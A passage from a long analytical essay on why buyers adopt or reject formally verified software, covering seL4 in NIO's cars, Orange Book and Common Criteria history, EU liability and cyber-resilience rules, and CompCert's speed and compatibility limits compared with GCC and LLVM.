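NIO's engineers do mention the proofs at seL4 events, where the audience already cares about verification. Qu listed the kernel's strengths in safety-critical systems and formal verification, and the abstract of his seL4 Summit talk, *seL4 in software defined vehicles* (2024), promises safety, reliability and performance. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2024) offers an outside explanation, arguing that an open-source operating system of this kind is valuable because a few companies dominate the market. BlackBerry's QNX, a commercial microkernel without a comparable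 proof, is in more than 275 million cars.

So NIO did want auditability for its own engineers. As a customer, it could not check its supplier's product, so it made its own. Its engineers can now read and repair the code, but that doesn't give NIO's customers or anyone else outside the company a way to check it.

Most of the effort went into things other than proof. If the SkyOS-M team averaged 20 people over two years, the work took about 40 person-years, nearly four times as much as the original correctness proof. In the notation used earlier, NIO paid a high *P*, but *r*, the value of everything besides auditability, was probably high enough to explain the purchase. The case does show that a company will take a proved kernel when the proof adds nothing to the price.

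In 2021 Li Auto, Horizon Robotics and Ghost Locomotion also announced that they were building self-driving technology with seL4. The deployments that Heiser described in 2026 include NIO's but none by these three companies.

### Why a free, fast kernel is hard to adopt

seL4 comes without a file system, networking or even device drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". A system in which one program merely calls another already involves about 50 kernel objects that somebody has to set up. NIO had to write its own services for processes, devices, files and networking, as well as an interface that ordinary programs could use. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had a similar experience when it moved NASA's standard flight software to seL4. The software was designed to be portable, but so much was missing underneath it that the engineers ended up creating a new operating system, Magnetite.

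seL4's developers have a strong reason to leave features out, because the effort of verifying code grows with roughly the square of the size of its specification. A kernel with more built in would be easier to use but much harder to verify.

Expertise is also scarce. Heiser says that most successful deployments so far either closely involved seL4's creators or came from companies that hired several graduates of his university, UNSW Sydney. NIO fits the pattern, since Yanyan Shen, the architect in charge of its seL4-based system, earned his doctorate there. Even so, Qu said the shortage of developers with microkernel experience remained a problem.

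Companies also use seL4 to run virtual machines containing old software that they can't afford to rewrite. Collins did this with its drone software, which needed no changes. This is a sensible first step, but it limits the value of the proof. The kernel stops an intruder from getting out of the virtual machine, but everything inside remains as vulnerable as before. *Intelligent Vehicle Security Needs a Verified Operating System* (Heiser, 2023) reported that most deployments were still of this type and depended on large amounts of unverified code.

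Several groups now offer ready-made systems. Heiser's own, LionsOS, consists of small modules that a designer combines for each use. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Heiser says that such systems have removed what was the biggest barrier to adoption. He has a stake in LionsOS, and it's too early to tell from sales whether he is right.

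### Configurations without a proof

The proofs do not cover every version of seL4. They apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, though most modern chips have several. They also leave out the newer scheduling mechanisms for mixed-criticality systems, in which safety-critical tasks share a processor with less important ones. These mechanisms let a designer limit an Ethernet driver to 2 microseconds in every 10, so that it can't delay a control task for long. In 2020 Heiser, Klein and Andronick expected to finish the proof for these mechanisms within months, but Heiser now expects it in 2027.

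Until recently, seL4's proofs also didn't cover most of the hardware it ran on. Gerwin Klein, who led the original verification, reports in the 2025 abstracts that when a DARPA project began in 2024, the proofs held for only five of the 29 platforms seL4 ran on. His team has since raised the proved share of Arm platforms from 13% to 90%.

At least one company has been willing to build on an unproved version of seL4. Neutrality, a Swiss start-up, is developing a system for servers with hundreds of cores that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and it began before anyone had verified that arrangement. ABB, which makes control equipment for power grids and railways, has evaluated seL4 for mixed-criticality systems, but an evaluation is far from a finished product. It isn't publicly clear which configuration NIO's cars use. A company that ships an unproved version still gets a small, well-tested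 kernel, so its choice would be evidence that it values seL4's design, and perhaps its reputation, more than the proof.

### Who pays for new proofs

Heiser credits the NCSC and DARPA with funding continued work on the kernel's verification. The Cyberagentur, a German government agency, is funding the multicore proof and the verification of LionsOS. Private funding is more indirect. NIO is a premium member of the seL4 Foundation and sponsors LionsOS, and the Foundation has paid to maintain the tool that checks the compiled kernel.

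Private funding for seL4's proofs would probably be low even if many firms wanted them, so the low funding doesn't show that companies place little value on proofs. The proofs are open to everyone, so a carmaker benefits from a new one whether or not it contributed, and so do its competitors. Each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

The owner of such a technology has a similar problem, which contributed to the decision by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, to drop the seL4 group in 2021. CSIRO had taken over NICTA in 2015. When it helped set up the Foundation, CSIRO (2020) still praised seL4 as an example of its international impact, but the group was already shrinking. Trustworthy Systems says the group went from over 50 people to fewer than 20 in two years.

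In May 2021 CSIRO announced that it would no longer maintain the seL4 research group. A spokesperson told iTnews that formal methods were a mature technology and "now well supported outside the organisation" (*Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*). CSIRO was concentrating on AI. In June its chief executive, Larry Marshall, gave a Senate committee a more commercial explanation. He said that because seL4 was mature and open source, it was hard to see how Australia could build an industry on it, and that CSIRO didn't think a company around it was feasible there (Sadler, *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*).

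Heiser disputed both points. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done* (2021), he listed open problems, including multicore verification, timing guarantees and proofs about whole systems. He also conceded that verified software was still more expensive to produce than ordinary software, which he considered a reason for more research. In response to Marshall's commercial argument, he said that seL4 had already led to several new companies. He added that Marshall had confused seL4 with an older, unverified kernel from the same family, which had been used on billions of Qualcomm chips and Apple devices.

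UNSW gave the group six months of funding, as iTnews reported in *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*, and the group has worked there since. The multicore and scheduling proofs are still unfinished five years later, which supports Heiser's view of the research. Marshall had a better case on revenue, because the companies around seL4 sell services and operating systems, while the kernel itself earns nothing for whoever pays to verify it.

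### Stronger proofs or more customers?

Some of seL4's supporters now think that proof is no longer the main difficulty. Martin Dehnel-Wild is chief scientist of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, and he used to lead the British government's formal methods team. In his keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), he argues that widespread security depends "far less on stronger proofs" than on meeting customers in the messy conditions they work in. He says most of the remaining obstacles are self-inflicted, because researchers promised too much, built tools that were painful to use, and stayed in the lab when customers needed support.

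Kry10 would gain if customers accepted his argument, but the history of NIO and MEP fits it quite well. Neither company has said it needed a stronger theorem. NIO's engineers needed drivers, services and colleagues who understood microkernels.

A panel at the same summit discussed a different explanation, in which regulators matter more. The argument is that nobody invests in maturing the technology without a market, the market doesn't grow until authorities require the technology, and authorities won't require it until it is mature. On this view, better support for customers would help, but some government would still have to move first.

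EU regulation may be starting to create demand for verified kernels such as seL4. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for products that contain software, and manufacturers can show that they comply by following official standards. June Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, found that the draft standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. The maker of a proved kernel would have had to produce weaker evidence as well, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors. She proposed three additions that recognise proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The drafters have accepted them, but the standard isn't final. If the final version keeps them, a manufacturer could choose seL4 because it makes compliance cheaper, whether or not it values the proofs themselves.

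## Do buyers pay for high assurance when no rule rewards it?

The US government tried to create a market for highly assured operating systems in the 1980s, long before CompCert or seL4 existed. The plan was for manufacturers to build the systems at their own expense, government experts to grade them, and customers to pay more for better grades, but most customers did not pay more. Lipner, who managed one of these projects, gives one of the fullest accounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

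Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer without any of them seeing files above their clearance, and no product on sale could do this. In 1972 a panel of experts recommended a security kernel, a small core that checks every access to information, that no program can tamper with, and that is simple enough to analyse completely. The panel estimated that doing without such systems cost $100 million a year.

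The Defense Department first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it switched to grading commercial products, hoping computer companies would build security into the systems they sold to everyone.

### From C1 to A1

The grades appeared in August 1983 in the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. NIST (1985) dates the final version to December 1985. Each class added to the one below it:

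| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None |
| C1 | Users can decide who may read or change their files |
| C2 | The system records who did what, and clears old data from storage before reusing it |
| B1 | The system labels information by classification and enforces the labels, whatever its users want |
| B2 | The maker bases the design on a formal model of the security policy |
| B3 | The maker gives a convincing argument that the specification fits the model |
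| A1 | The maker shows that fit by formal proof, using an approved verification tool |

For users, the biggest change came at B1, where mandatory controls began. These controls stop a person with a secret clearance from opening a top-secret file. They also stop a program that has read a secret file from writing to an unclassified one, because it might copy secrets there.

The A1 proof covered only the design, and MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) record the dispute over this in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built automated theorem provers, called stopping at the design a "travesty of mathematical proof", arguing that nobody should trust a program until someone has shown that the running code implements the design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI thought code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong. He also pointed out that by the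 time anyone had proved a whole system, its vendor would be three or four versions ahead.

Drafts of the Orange Book had included a class A2, with proof down to the source code, but this wasn't practical. In the early 1980s a specialist could verify roughly two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. At that rate a kernel of 10,000 lines would have taken one of them about 7 to 20 years. (The pace didn't improve much, since the seL4 proof averaged about three lines a day.)

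The government's evaluation centre, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), expected vendors to earn a C2 grade for their existing products, add labels to reach B1, and then build B2 to A1 systems as the market grew. Staff at the centre called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They also assumed that ordinary companies would come to want mandatory controls. According to Lipner, many but not all vendors believed this.

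The first results should have been a warning. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a candidate for a C2 rating, but in 1984 it got only the lower C1, apparently because it didn't clear old data from reused storage. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the system too much. A competing product, ACF2, cleared the data and got a C2.

Evaluators also began to insist on design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required very little design documentation at those levels. Vendors hired people to write the documents, which served the evaluators rather than the developers. So vendors were paying for documents an outsider could inspect, without necessarily building the product any differently.

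### Why DEC cancelled its security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which made the VAX computers, aimed for A1. Its security kernel, which Paul Karger and his fellow engineers described in a 1991 retrospective, hosted several isolated virtual machines on one VAX. Each could run one of DEC's ordinary operating systems, so customers could keep using familiar software.

DEC conceived the project in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but full field testing outside the company began only in late 1989. By then the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. Its formal specification would have been over 12,000 lines long, but the team never finished it. The engineers were still confident that the kernel could get an A1 rating, and the field test went well. DEC cancelled the project in 1990 without having sold the product.

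Lipner made the decision to cancel. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote him as saying that the market was too small and that cancelling was better business than keeping an unprofitable product. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. The technical work kept its value, since Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko were still drawing lessons from it two decades later in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (2012).

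Lipner had a decision to defend, so his explanation needs outside support, and other companies provide some. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system in the mid-1980s and then gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to market it. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to receive an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff said an A1 rating would open up at most 5 percent more of the market than a B3 rating, so Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

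That answer may be the closest this history comes to measuring what buyers would pay for proof alone. A1 required no security features beyond those of B3, only stronger evidence that the design was right. In the notation used earlier, *r*, the value of the rest of the package, was nearly the same for both ratings, so the difference in demand came mostly from *a*, the value of auditability. But the answer was only an estimate of extra customers, not of the price any of them would have paid. B3 was already a demanding grade, so the 5 percent covers only the last step, from B3 to A1.

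DEC also faced export controls, which its engineers called "extremely onerous" and thought would probably have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. Losing those sales would have shrunk an already small market. But the controls applied to both B3 and A1 systems, so they can't explain why Honeywell expected so little from the higher A1 rating.

The product was also out of date. It ran on a VAX model that was slow and expensive compared with newer ones, and potential users criticised the lack of Ethernet support, which DEC had left out to save time. It was designed for many people sharing one machine, when much of the world had moved to workstations. DEC had plans to fix all this but didn't believe sales would cover the cost. The long development that high assurance required probably caused much of the delay, so these faults were partly a result of making the product auditable.

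DEC stopped before getting a rating, so slow evaluation could have influenced its decision only if the company expected a long wait. It had reason to expect one, since Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network, spent five years in evaluation before receiving its A1 rating in 1991. But SCOMP had its rating by 1985 and still hardly sold.

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a cycle in which assurance and evaluation made products late and expensive, so buyers chose newer, less secure ones, and the small sales then raised the cost of each copy. The causes are hard to separate completely, but weak demand looks like the main one because only it clearly fits the cases of DEC, IBM and Honeywell.

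### What agencies required and what they bought

Government agencies were the most likely customers, and the evaluation centre existed largely for their benefit. One of MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewees recalled that agencies issued requests for proposals that implied strong security requirements, then waived or weakened those requirements. *NetTop 8 Years Later* reports that by the end of the 1990s, NSA's Advisory Board saw commercial products without the necessary security dominating the government's most sensitive systems. The board also thought the government market was too small to change what vendors built.

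A more modest requirement did better. In 1987 a government committee told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors had completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and 32 by 1998. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated, so agencies could soon hardly buy one without a C2 rating.

Lipner lists 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of them repeat evaluations of the same product. Sixty were at C2 or B1 and only four at A1.

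Even a C2 rating could mean little in practice. In 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT covered only a standalone computer with its floppy drives disabled. Defence users were increasingly adopting Windows NT, and presumably few of them ran it that way. The Orange Book had the same weakness in general. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book, notes that its classes were explicitly for standalone computers, and by the 1990s computers were joining networks.

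Private companies had even less reason to buy. Banks mainly wanted to stop people altering data without permission, whereas the Orange Book concentrated on keeping data secret. They also had no system of clearances for the labels to enforce. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers would not use mandatory controls.

The military had trouble with them too. In an experiment by the Naval Research Laboratory, a message system that followed the standard security model was almost unusable. Under that model, an officer who has just read a secret message may be unable to send a routine reply to an uncleared colleague, because the system cannot determine whether the reply contains secrets.

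This weakens the Orange Book as a test of willingness to pay for assurance, because its higher classes tied strong evidence to features that few customers wanted. A bank willing to pay for a proof about something simpler had no suitable class to ask for. Some buyers may also not have known what was on offer. In 1991 the National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* listed lack of consumer awareness among the market's problems. The defence agencies didn't have that excuse, since they had helped to design the scheme.

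### High assurance under the Common Criteria

European governments objected to tying features to assurance. The Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s, mostly separated the two, so a maker could seek a high assurance level for a product with simple functions. This removed one excuse for the poor sales, but high-assurance operating systems still did not spread. When Lipner wrote his history, an updated SCOMP was the only one of the Orange Book's high-assurance systems still on sale.

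High-level evaluation still happens in a few places. Green Hills had its INTEGRITY-178B operating system certified at level 6 in 2008. Makers of chips for smart cards and passports regularly seek high-level certification because governments and banks ask for it.

From the late 1990s, independent researchers kept finding security holes in commercial products, and products evaluated under the Common Criteria did no better than others. The member countries eventually concluded that detailed inspections of ordinary products, with all their design documents, brought no benefit, and moved to narrow lists of features with tests for each. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

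Few of those products were backed by any formal proof, so their record isn't good evidence against proof. It is better evidence against relying on paperwork, because an outsider could inspect a great deal about an evaluated product and still miss the flaws that attackers found.

### Mandates, credits and liability

A rule can reward assurance in several ways. A mandate requires it. A credit, like the one in aviation, saves the maker other costs. Liability makes the maker pay for harm but lets the maker choose how to prevent it.

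The Orange Book became a mandate whenever an agency required one of its classes in a contract. "C2 by '92" shows that a mandate can spread features that vendors can add to their standard products. Mandates for higher classes failed. The agency that wanted the computer could usually drop the requirement itself, and had good reason to, because the compliant product was older and more expensive.

The same temptation exists in aviation, but the manufacturer cannot waive level A. Only the certification authority can decide what evidence is enough, and it is not the party waiting for the aircraft. This difference probably explains more than the wording of the two standards does.

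The credit that DO-178C allows supplements that mandate, and the combination has the best record so far, though only one aircraft computer has received the credit. A credit is worth little without a mandate, because a proof can't replace tests that nobody requires. NIO adopted seL4 without any known credit, but the proof was free.

Liability has hardly been tested as a reason to buy high assurance, because software makers have long used licence terms to disclaim most responsibility for defects. The history of CompCert and seL4 therefore contains no clear case of a company buying a proof to avoid being sued.

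### New liability and security rules in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may start to change that. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the EU market after that date. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless, and the maker can't use licence terms to exclude liability.

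Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It doesn't cover property they use exclusively for work or data they use for professional purposes. Free software from outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into its own product can still be liable for that product.

The directive may reward auditability indirectly. A court can order a maker to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect that seems likely if the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The maker can rebut these presumptions, which should be easier with a proof or a complete design record than with a process nobody can explain.

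Makers also have a defence if the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove that defence. It will be harder to use for errors that an available verification tool would have caught. Even so, a company might find insurance or extra testing cheaper than verification. Liability gives it a financial reason to cause less harm, and a process that outsiders can check is only one way to do that.

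The Cyber Resilience Act is mandatory, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. It covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The main requirements apply 15 months after that date. Makers of most products may assess their own compliance, so in many cases no outsider will examine the design before sale.

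If the operating-system standard keeps the provisions June Andronick proposed on formal proof, the Act will combine a mandate with something close to credit for formal proof, as aviation rules do. But the Act excludes cars covered by EU type-approval rules, certified aviation equipment, and products made solely for defence or national security. Airbus, NIO's cars and the military users of seL4 therefore fall largely outside it, and any new demand would have to come from makers of other connected products.

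## Why did most developers keep GCC and LLVM?

CompCert has been publicly available since 2008, but outside a few safety-critical industries nearly everyone who writes C still compiles it with GCC or LLVM. Speed is the obvious explanation. Airbus and MTU were replacing unoptimised code, but most other developers would have to give up a strong optimiser to use CompCert.

### How much slower CompCert's code is

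GCC has numbered optimisation levels, and released software usually uses level 2. Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports that CompCert's PowerPC code ran 7% slower than GCC's at level 1 and 12% slower than at level 2. Leroy wrote that CompCert was "not going to win any prize in high performance computing", but that its code was fast enough for critical embedded systems.

In *CompCert - A Formally Verified Optimizing Compiler*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) reported that CompCert's code on PowerPC and ARM processors was about 10% slower than GCC's at optimization level 1, 15% slower at level 2 and 20% slower at level 3. On 32-bit x86, the family used in most PCs, it was about 20% slower at level 1, partly because those processors have few registers. The tests were small programs such as a Fourier transform, AES encryption and a ray tracer, so the results are weak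 evidence of how whole applications would perform.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, provide newer figures. Their main project was to move CompCert and its proofs from Coq to another proof assistant, Lean, but they also compared the original CompCert with a current GCC at level 2 on a 64-bit x86 processor. On 29 small programs, CompCert's code took 26% longer. They then tried programs from SPEC CPU2026, a standard set of benchmarks based on real applications:

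| Program | What it does | Lines of C | Extra running time with CompCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron | Particle transport | 3,832 | 119% |
| TeaLeaf | Heat conduction | 4,284 | 59% |
| LBM | Fluid simulation | 1,016 | 54% |
| NAB | Molecular modelling | 17,776 | 52% |
| Zstd | Compression | 34,920 | 39% |
| SQLite | Database | 232,586 | 1% |

The six average about 50% (geometric mean). These are single runs on small inputs rather than official SPEC scores, so the exact percentages may shift, but most of the gaps are too large to be noise.

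The slowdown therefore depends mostly on the kind of program. The simulations spend their time in loops over arrays of numbers, which GCC's optimiser can speed up in many ways. A database spends more of its time on branches and memory lookups, which probably explains why SQLite barely slowed down.

### Why the loops are slow

CompCert lacks most loop optimisations. It also doesn't vectorise, which means using instructions that process several numbers at once. Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*, give an example from matrix arithmetic. In slightly simplified form, the innermost loop is:

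```c
for (int k = 0; k < n; k++)
    C[i][j] += alpha * A[i][k] * A[j][k];
```

Computing the address of `C[i][j]` takes several instructions. Since `i` and `j` don't change inside this loop, the address doesn't either. Code compiled by GCC computes it once, before the loop, but code compiled by the standard CompCert recomputes it on every iteration.

Monniaux and Six added this optimisation to their own version of CompCert and proved it correct. Their compiler puts a copy of the loop's first round in front of the loop. A second pass then removes repeated calculations from the remaining rounds, because their results are already in registers. On an Intel server processor, this cut the matrix program's running time by 55%, compared with 56% for GCC at level 2.

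A verified compiler can match GCC on a particular loop once someone has proved the right optimisation, but each proof takes work. CompCert's pass for inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function, has about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof. Other researchers' more general set of optimisations for CompCert has about 53,000 lines. Another proved optimisation, published in 2009, never reached the official compiler, mainly because it took too long on large functions.

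Even with their additions, Monniaux and Six's version produced code that was on average 8% to 29% slower than GCC's at optimisation level 2, depending on the processor. In the worst cases, the code took almost three times as long to run. They list several optimisations that were still missing, including replacing multiplications in address calculations with faster additions, and starting the next round of a loop before the current one has finished.

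Two CompCert researchers describe its level of optimisation as "dissuasive" for embedded software less critical than avionics. They also mention that someone adapted seL4 so that CompCert could compile it, but the resulting kernel was too slow. This is one of the clearest cases of speed ruling CompCert out, because a verified compiler would have suited a verified kernel unusually well. Speed wasn't the only objection, though. Heiser also worried that the two proofs might use different semantics for C.

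### Software that CompCert cannot compile

Many developers rule out CompCert before comparing speeds because it compiles only C. A company whose product is written in C++, as much large software is, would have to rewrite it in C to use CompCert.

Even a program written in C may not compile with CompCert. CompCert accepts all of MISRA C 2004, a restricted form of C for critical software, and nearly all of the C99 standard. The exceptions include arrays whose length is set at run time. Programs also use extensions that aren't in the standard. For example, GCC and LLVM let programmers mark a function as having no side effects or a line as unreachable. Code that depends on such extensions is hard to move to any other compiler.

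Only six SPEC CPU2026 benchmarks are written entirely in C and stay within the subset of C that CompCert supports, and Wang and colleagues used all of them. All six benchmarks compiled without source changes, including SQLite, which has more than 230,000 lines, so the subset is large enough for serious software.

CompCert also supported few processors. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* lists ARM, PowerPC and 32-bit x86. Newer versions of the compiler also support 64-bit processors, but it works best with those that have separate instructions for reading memory and doing arithmetic, because its developers designed it for them. It doesn't use the x86 instructions that do both. Until about 2015, CompCert also had only rudimentary support for debuggers, the tools programmers use to pause a program and inspect its variables.

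Combining CompCert's output with other code can also cause errors. A compiler's calling convention sets where a function finds its arguments, and on 64-bit x86, CompCert passes structures (groups of variables) differently from GCC. In 20 of Wang and colleagues' test programs, code compiled by CompCert passed a structure to a function compiled by GCC, and the function read the wrong place. The same programs worked when one compiler built everything. A team therefore can't always try CompCert on one file at a time or link its output with a precompiled library.

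Commercial users of CompCert also need a paid licence from AbsInt, while GCC and LLVM are free. The fee must have put some people off, but seL4's history suggests that removing it wouldn't have been enough to make most developers switch. The seL4 kernel is free and fast but has few users because adopting it takes so much other work.

### Do compiler bugs matter to most developers?

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If a program has only one correct result and two compilers produce different results, at least one compiler is wrong.

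"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports bugs in every compiler tested, including commercial ones. AbsInt quotes its conclusion that, in CompCert, "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent". The middle end does most of the optimising. The researchers spent about six CPU-years (one processor running for six years) trying to make CompCert's development version produce wrong code, and failed.

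*Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) reports that later testing found mistakes in the code that official releases generate. This fits Monniaux and Boulmé's finding that the remaining bugs are mostly in the unproved stages. CompCert's main technical claim still holds up well, because the proof removed a kind of bug that every competitor had.

However, those bugs cause most developers little trouble. Monniaux says that in most industries compiler bugs are not a major concern compared with bugs in the application's own source code. He has spent years improving CompCert, so he has no obvious reason to play down the problem it solves. His remark is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, but it fits what is known about bugs in application code. Popescu and Lopes cite a study by Xu and colleagues that found over 4,000 bugs related to undefined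 behaviour in open-source software. CompCert's proof would not have fixed any of them, because it applies only to source programs without such errors.

Ordinary testing also gives developers some protection against compiler errors, because they test the compiled program. Leroy and colleagues point out that these tests rarely look for compiler errors systematically, and that the errors they miss can be hard to track down. But a company that already tests heavily would get less from a verified compiler's proof than one that doesn't.

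Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on servers that run one program at full capacity. If CompCert made the program 26% slower, the company would need to spend about $260,000 more on servers every year. If a compiler bug that reached customers would cost it $5 million, CompCert would have to prevent one such bug about every 19 years to be worth the money. Few companies have reason to expect them that often. On a device whose processor is idle most of the time, the slower code might add no expense, but a rare compiler bug might matter just as little.

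### What exploiting undefined behaviour is worth

GCC and LLVM don't only optimise harder than CompCert. They also make more use of undefined behaviour, and this can turn a small mistake in the source into a serious one. Popescu and Lopes give an example from the Linux kernel, which comes down to three lines:

```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

`tun` is a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address. The programmer wanted the second line to return an error if `tun` was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing, but the first line already reads from that address. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. On that assumption, `tun` can't be null once the first line has run, and the check is always false. The compiler deleted the check, which left a security hole in the kernel.

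CompCert's theorem would not have prevented this. CompCert's definition of C also treats reading through a null pointer as an error, and after an error the theorem allows the compiled program to do anything. Compiler makers responded with a flag that tells the optimiser to keep such checks, and the kernel's developers now build with it. For an operating system, losing a safety check is much worse than running a few unnecessary instructions. As Popescu and Lopes warn, the flag doesn't make the source correct, and a program with undefined behaviour remains unpredictable.

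Compilers exploit undefined behaviour because it sometimes makes code faster. Consider this loop:

```c
for (int i = 0; i <= n; ++i)
    a[i] = 42;
```

On a 64-bit processor, `i` usually has 32 bits and memory addresses have 64, so the program has to widen `i` on every pass through the loop. Keeping `i` in 64 bits from the start would be faster, but it could change how the program behaves. If `n` is the largest possible `int`, a 32-bit `i` would wrap round to a negative number instead of exceeding `n`, and the loop would continue, whereas a 64-bit `i` would go past `n` and the loop would stop. Because signed overflow is undefined, the compiler can ignore this case and use the faster version, which produces the 40% gain mentioned earlier.

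Such gains are rare, and Popescu and Lopes found in a broad test that they add up to very little. They switched off 18 such assumptions in LLVM, using six existing flags and twelve they wrote themselves. They then ran 129 performance tests on servers with Intel, AMD and ARM processors, using 24 programs that totaled 7.3 million lines and included video encoders, a circuit simulator and a database.

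Where a program did become slower, small improvements to the optimiser often recovered the loss, as did link-time optimisation, in which the compiler analyses all of a program's files together. The overall effect was probably small partly because modern processors work on many instructions at once, so a few extra ones often add no time. The simpler processors in many embedded devices work on fewer at once, so extra instructions are more likely to slow them down, and the study didn't test any of these processors.

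This result makes it hard to interpret developers' choices as a careful preference for speed. Anyone using GCC or LLVM can set a flag that makes signed overflow wrap around. The flag is free, requires no new compiler and would have preserved the check in `has_room`. But it is off by default, so developers who never consider it get the riskier behaviour, usually for very little extra speed. They could hardly have known how little, because this was the first rigorous large-scale study, and compiler writers commonly believed that undefined behaviour enabled valuable optimisations.

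However, compiler makers sometimes give up speed for compatibility. The language standard in some cases lets a compiler assume that a variable of an enumerated type (one with a fixed list of named values) holds a value in the expected range. Clang, the part of LLVM that reads C and C++, doesn't assume this by default because too many existing programs would break.

### How Alive2 checks LLVM's optimiser

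In *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, Lopes and Regehr describe two ways to get a more trustworthy compiler. Developers can write a new one designed for proof, as CompCert's developers did, or keep GCC or LLVM and accept weaker checks. Regehr had seen CompCert hold up under testing with Csmith, but he and Lopes worked on the second option.

*Alive2 Part 1* describes Alive2, a translation validation tool for LLVM's optimiser. The tool takes a function before and after optimisation and uses an automatic logic solver to try to prove that the new version does only what the old one allowed. If the new version is wrong, Alive2 gives the developer an input that shows the difference.

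Alive2 would accept deleting the check in `has_room`, because LLVM's rules leave that overflow undefined. It can show that the optimiser followed those rules, but not that the result is what the programmer wanted.

Alive2's guarantee is also weaker than CompCert's. Loops can run any number of times, so Alive2 checks only a limited number of iterations. It also stops if a proof takes too much time or memory, so it can miss bugs. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) accepted this because they wanted the tool to run automatically and never raise a false alarm.

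Lopes and Regehr first used an older version of Alive2 to check how LLVM optimised small, automatically generated functions of three instructions each, and found several bugs. *Alive2 Part 2* describes how they later ran Alive2 on tests that LLVM's developers had already written. *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model for Bounded Translation Validation* reports that Alive2 had by then found 50 bugs and that developers had used it for more than 100 changes to LLVM.

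LLVM's users benefit from this checking without having to buy a licence, change their source or accept slower code, because it happens during the compiler's development. The cost of checking is also roughly fixed, whereas the cost of slower code grows with every machine that runs it. Some of the bugs that would have given developers a reason to switch to CompCert are now disappearing from LLVM.

But this does little for auditability. A company that buys a program built with LLVM gets no evidence that the compiler translated that program correctly. Someone with the source could run Alive2 during their own build, but Alive2 would check only the optimiser's work, not the final machine code. Checking GCC's whole translation of a program is possible, as seL4 shows, but Monniaux knows of no other large-scale example. He and Six suspect the method is limited or needs a lot of new work for each program.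 So a developer who wanted to keep GCC and have a complete proof had no product to buy.

### Speed, features or habit?

Missing features probably kept more developers from switching than speed did. A team that writes C++ can't use a compiler that doesn't support the language, however fast the compiled code is. In the notation used earlier, *P* for such a team includes rewriting the whole product, so we can infer almost nothing from its refusal about *a*, the value it places on auditability.

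Speed is enough to explain why developers of simulations and other numerical software in C kept GCC and LLVM. Making a program take 50% longer to run, or twice as long, is a large sacrifice for protection against compiler bugs that may never affect it. These developers might still accept some slowdown in exchange for auditability, but CompCert never offered it to them with only a small one.

We can learn more from developers of C programs like SQLite. CompCert may compile their code without changes, and the compiled program may run almost as fast, so *P* is mostly the licence fee and the work of switching. If they know about CompCert and still don't want it, they probably place a low value on what the proof adds. Habit also helps explain their choice, since GCC and LLVM come with familiar tools and most programmers have never had a reason to look for another compiler. Habit is hard to separate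 from low perceived benefit, because people rarely reconsider a tool that seems to work.

We don't have good figures for how many developers fall into each group. The evidence is mainly benchmarks and the opinions of compiler researchers, and a proper breakdown would require a survey of people who considered CompCert and rejected it. Even so, speed can't be the whole explanation, because developers keep GCC for code that would lose only 1% of its speed under CompCert as well as for code that would lose half.

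## When did mainstream software accept proofs or pay for inspection?

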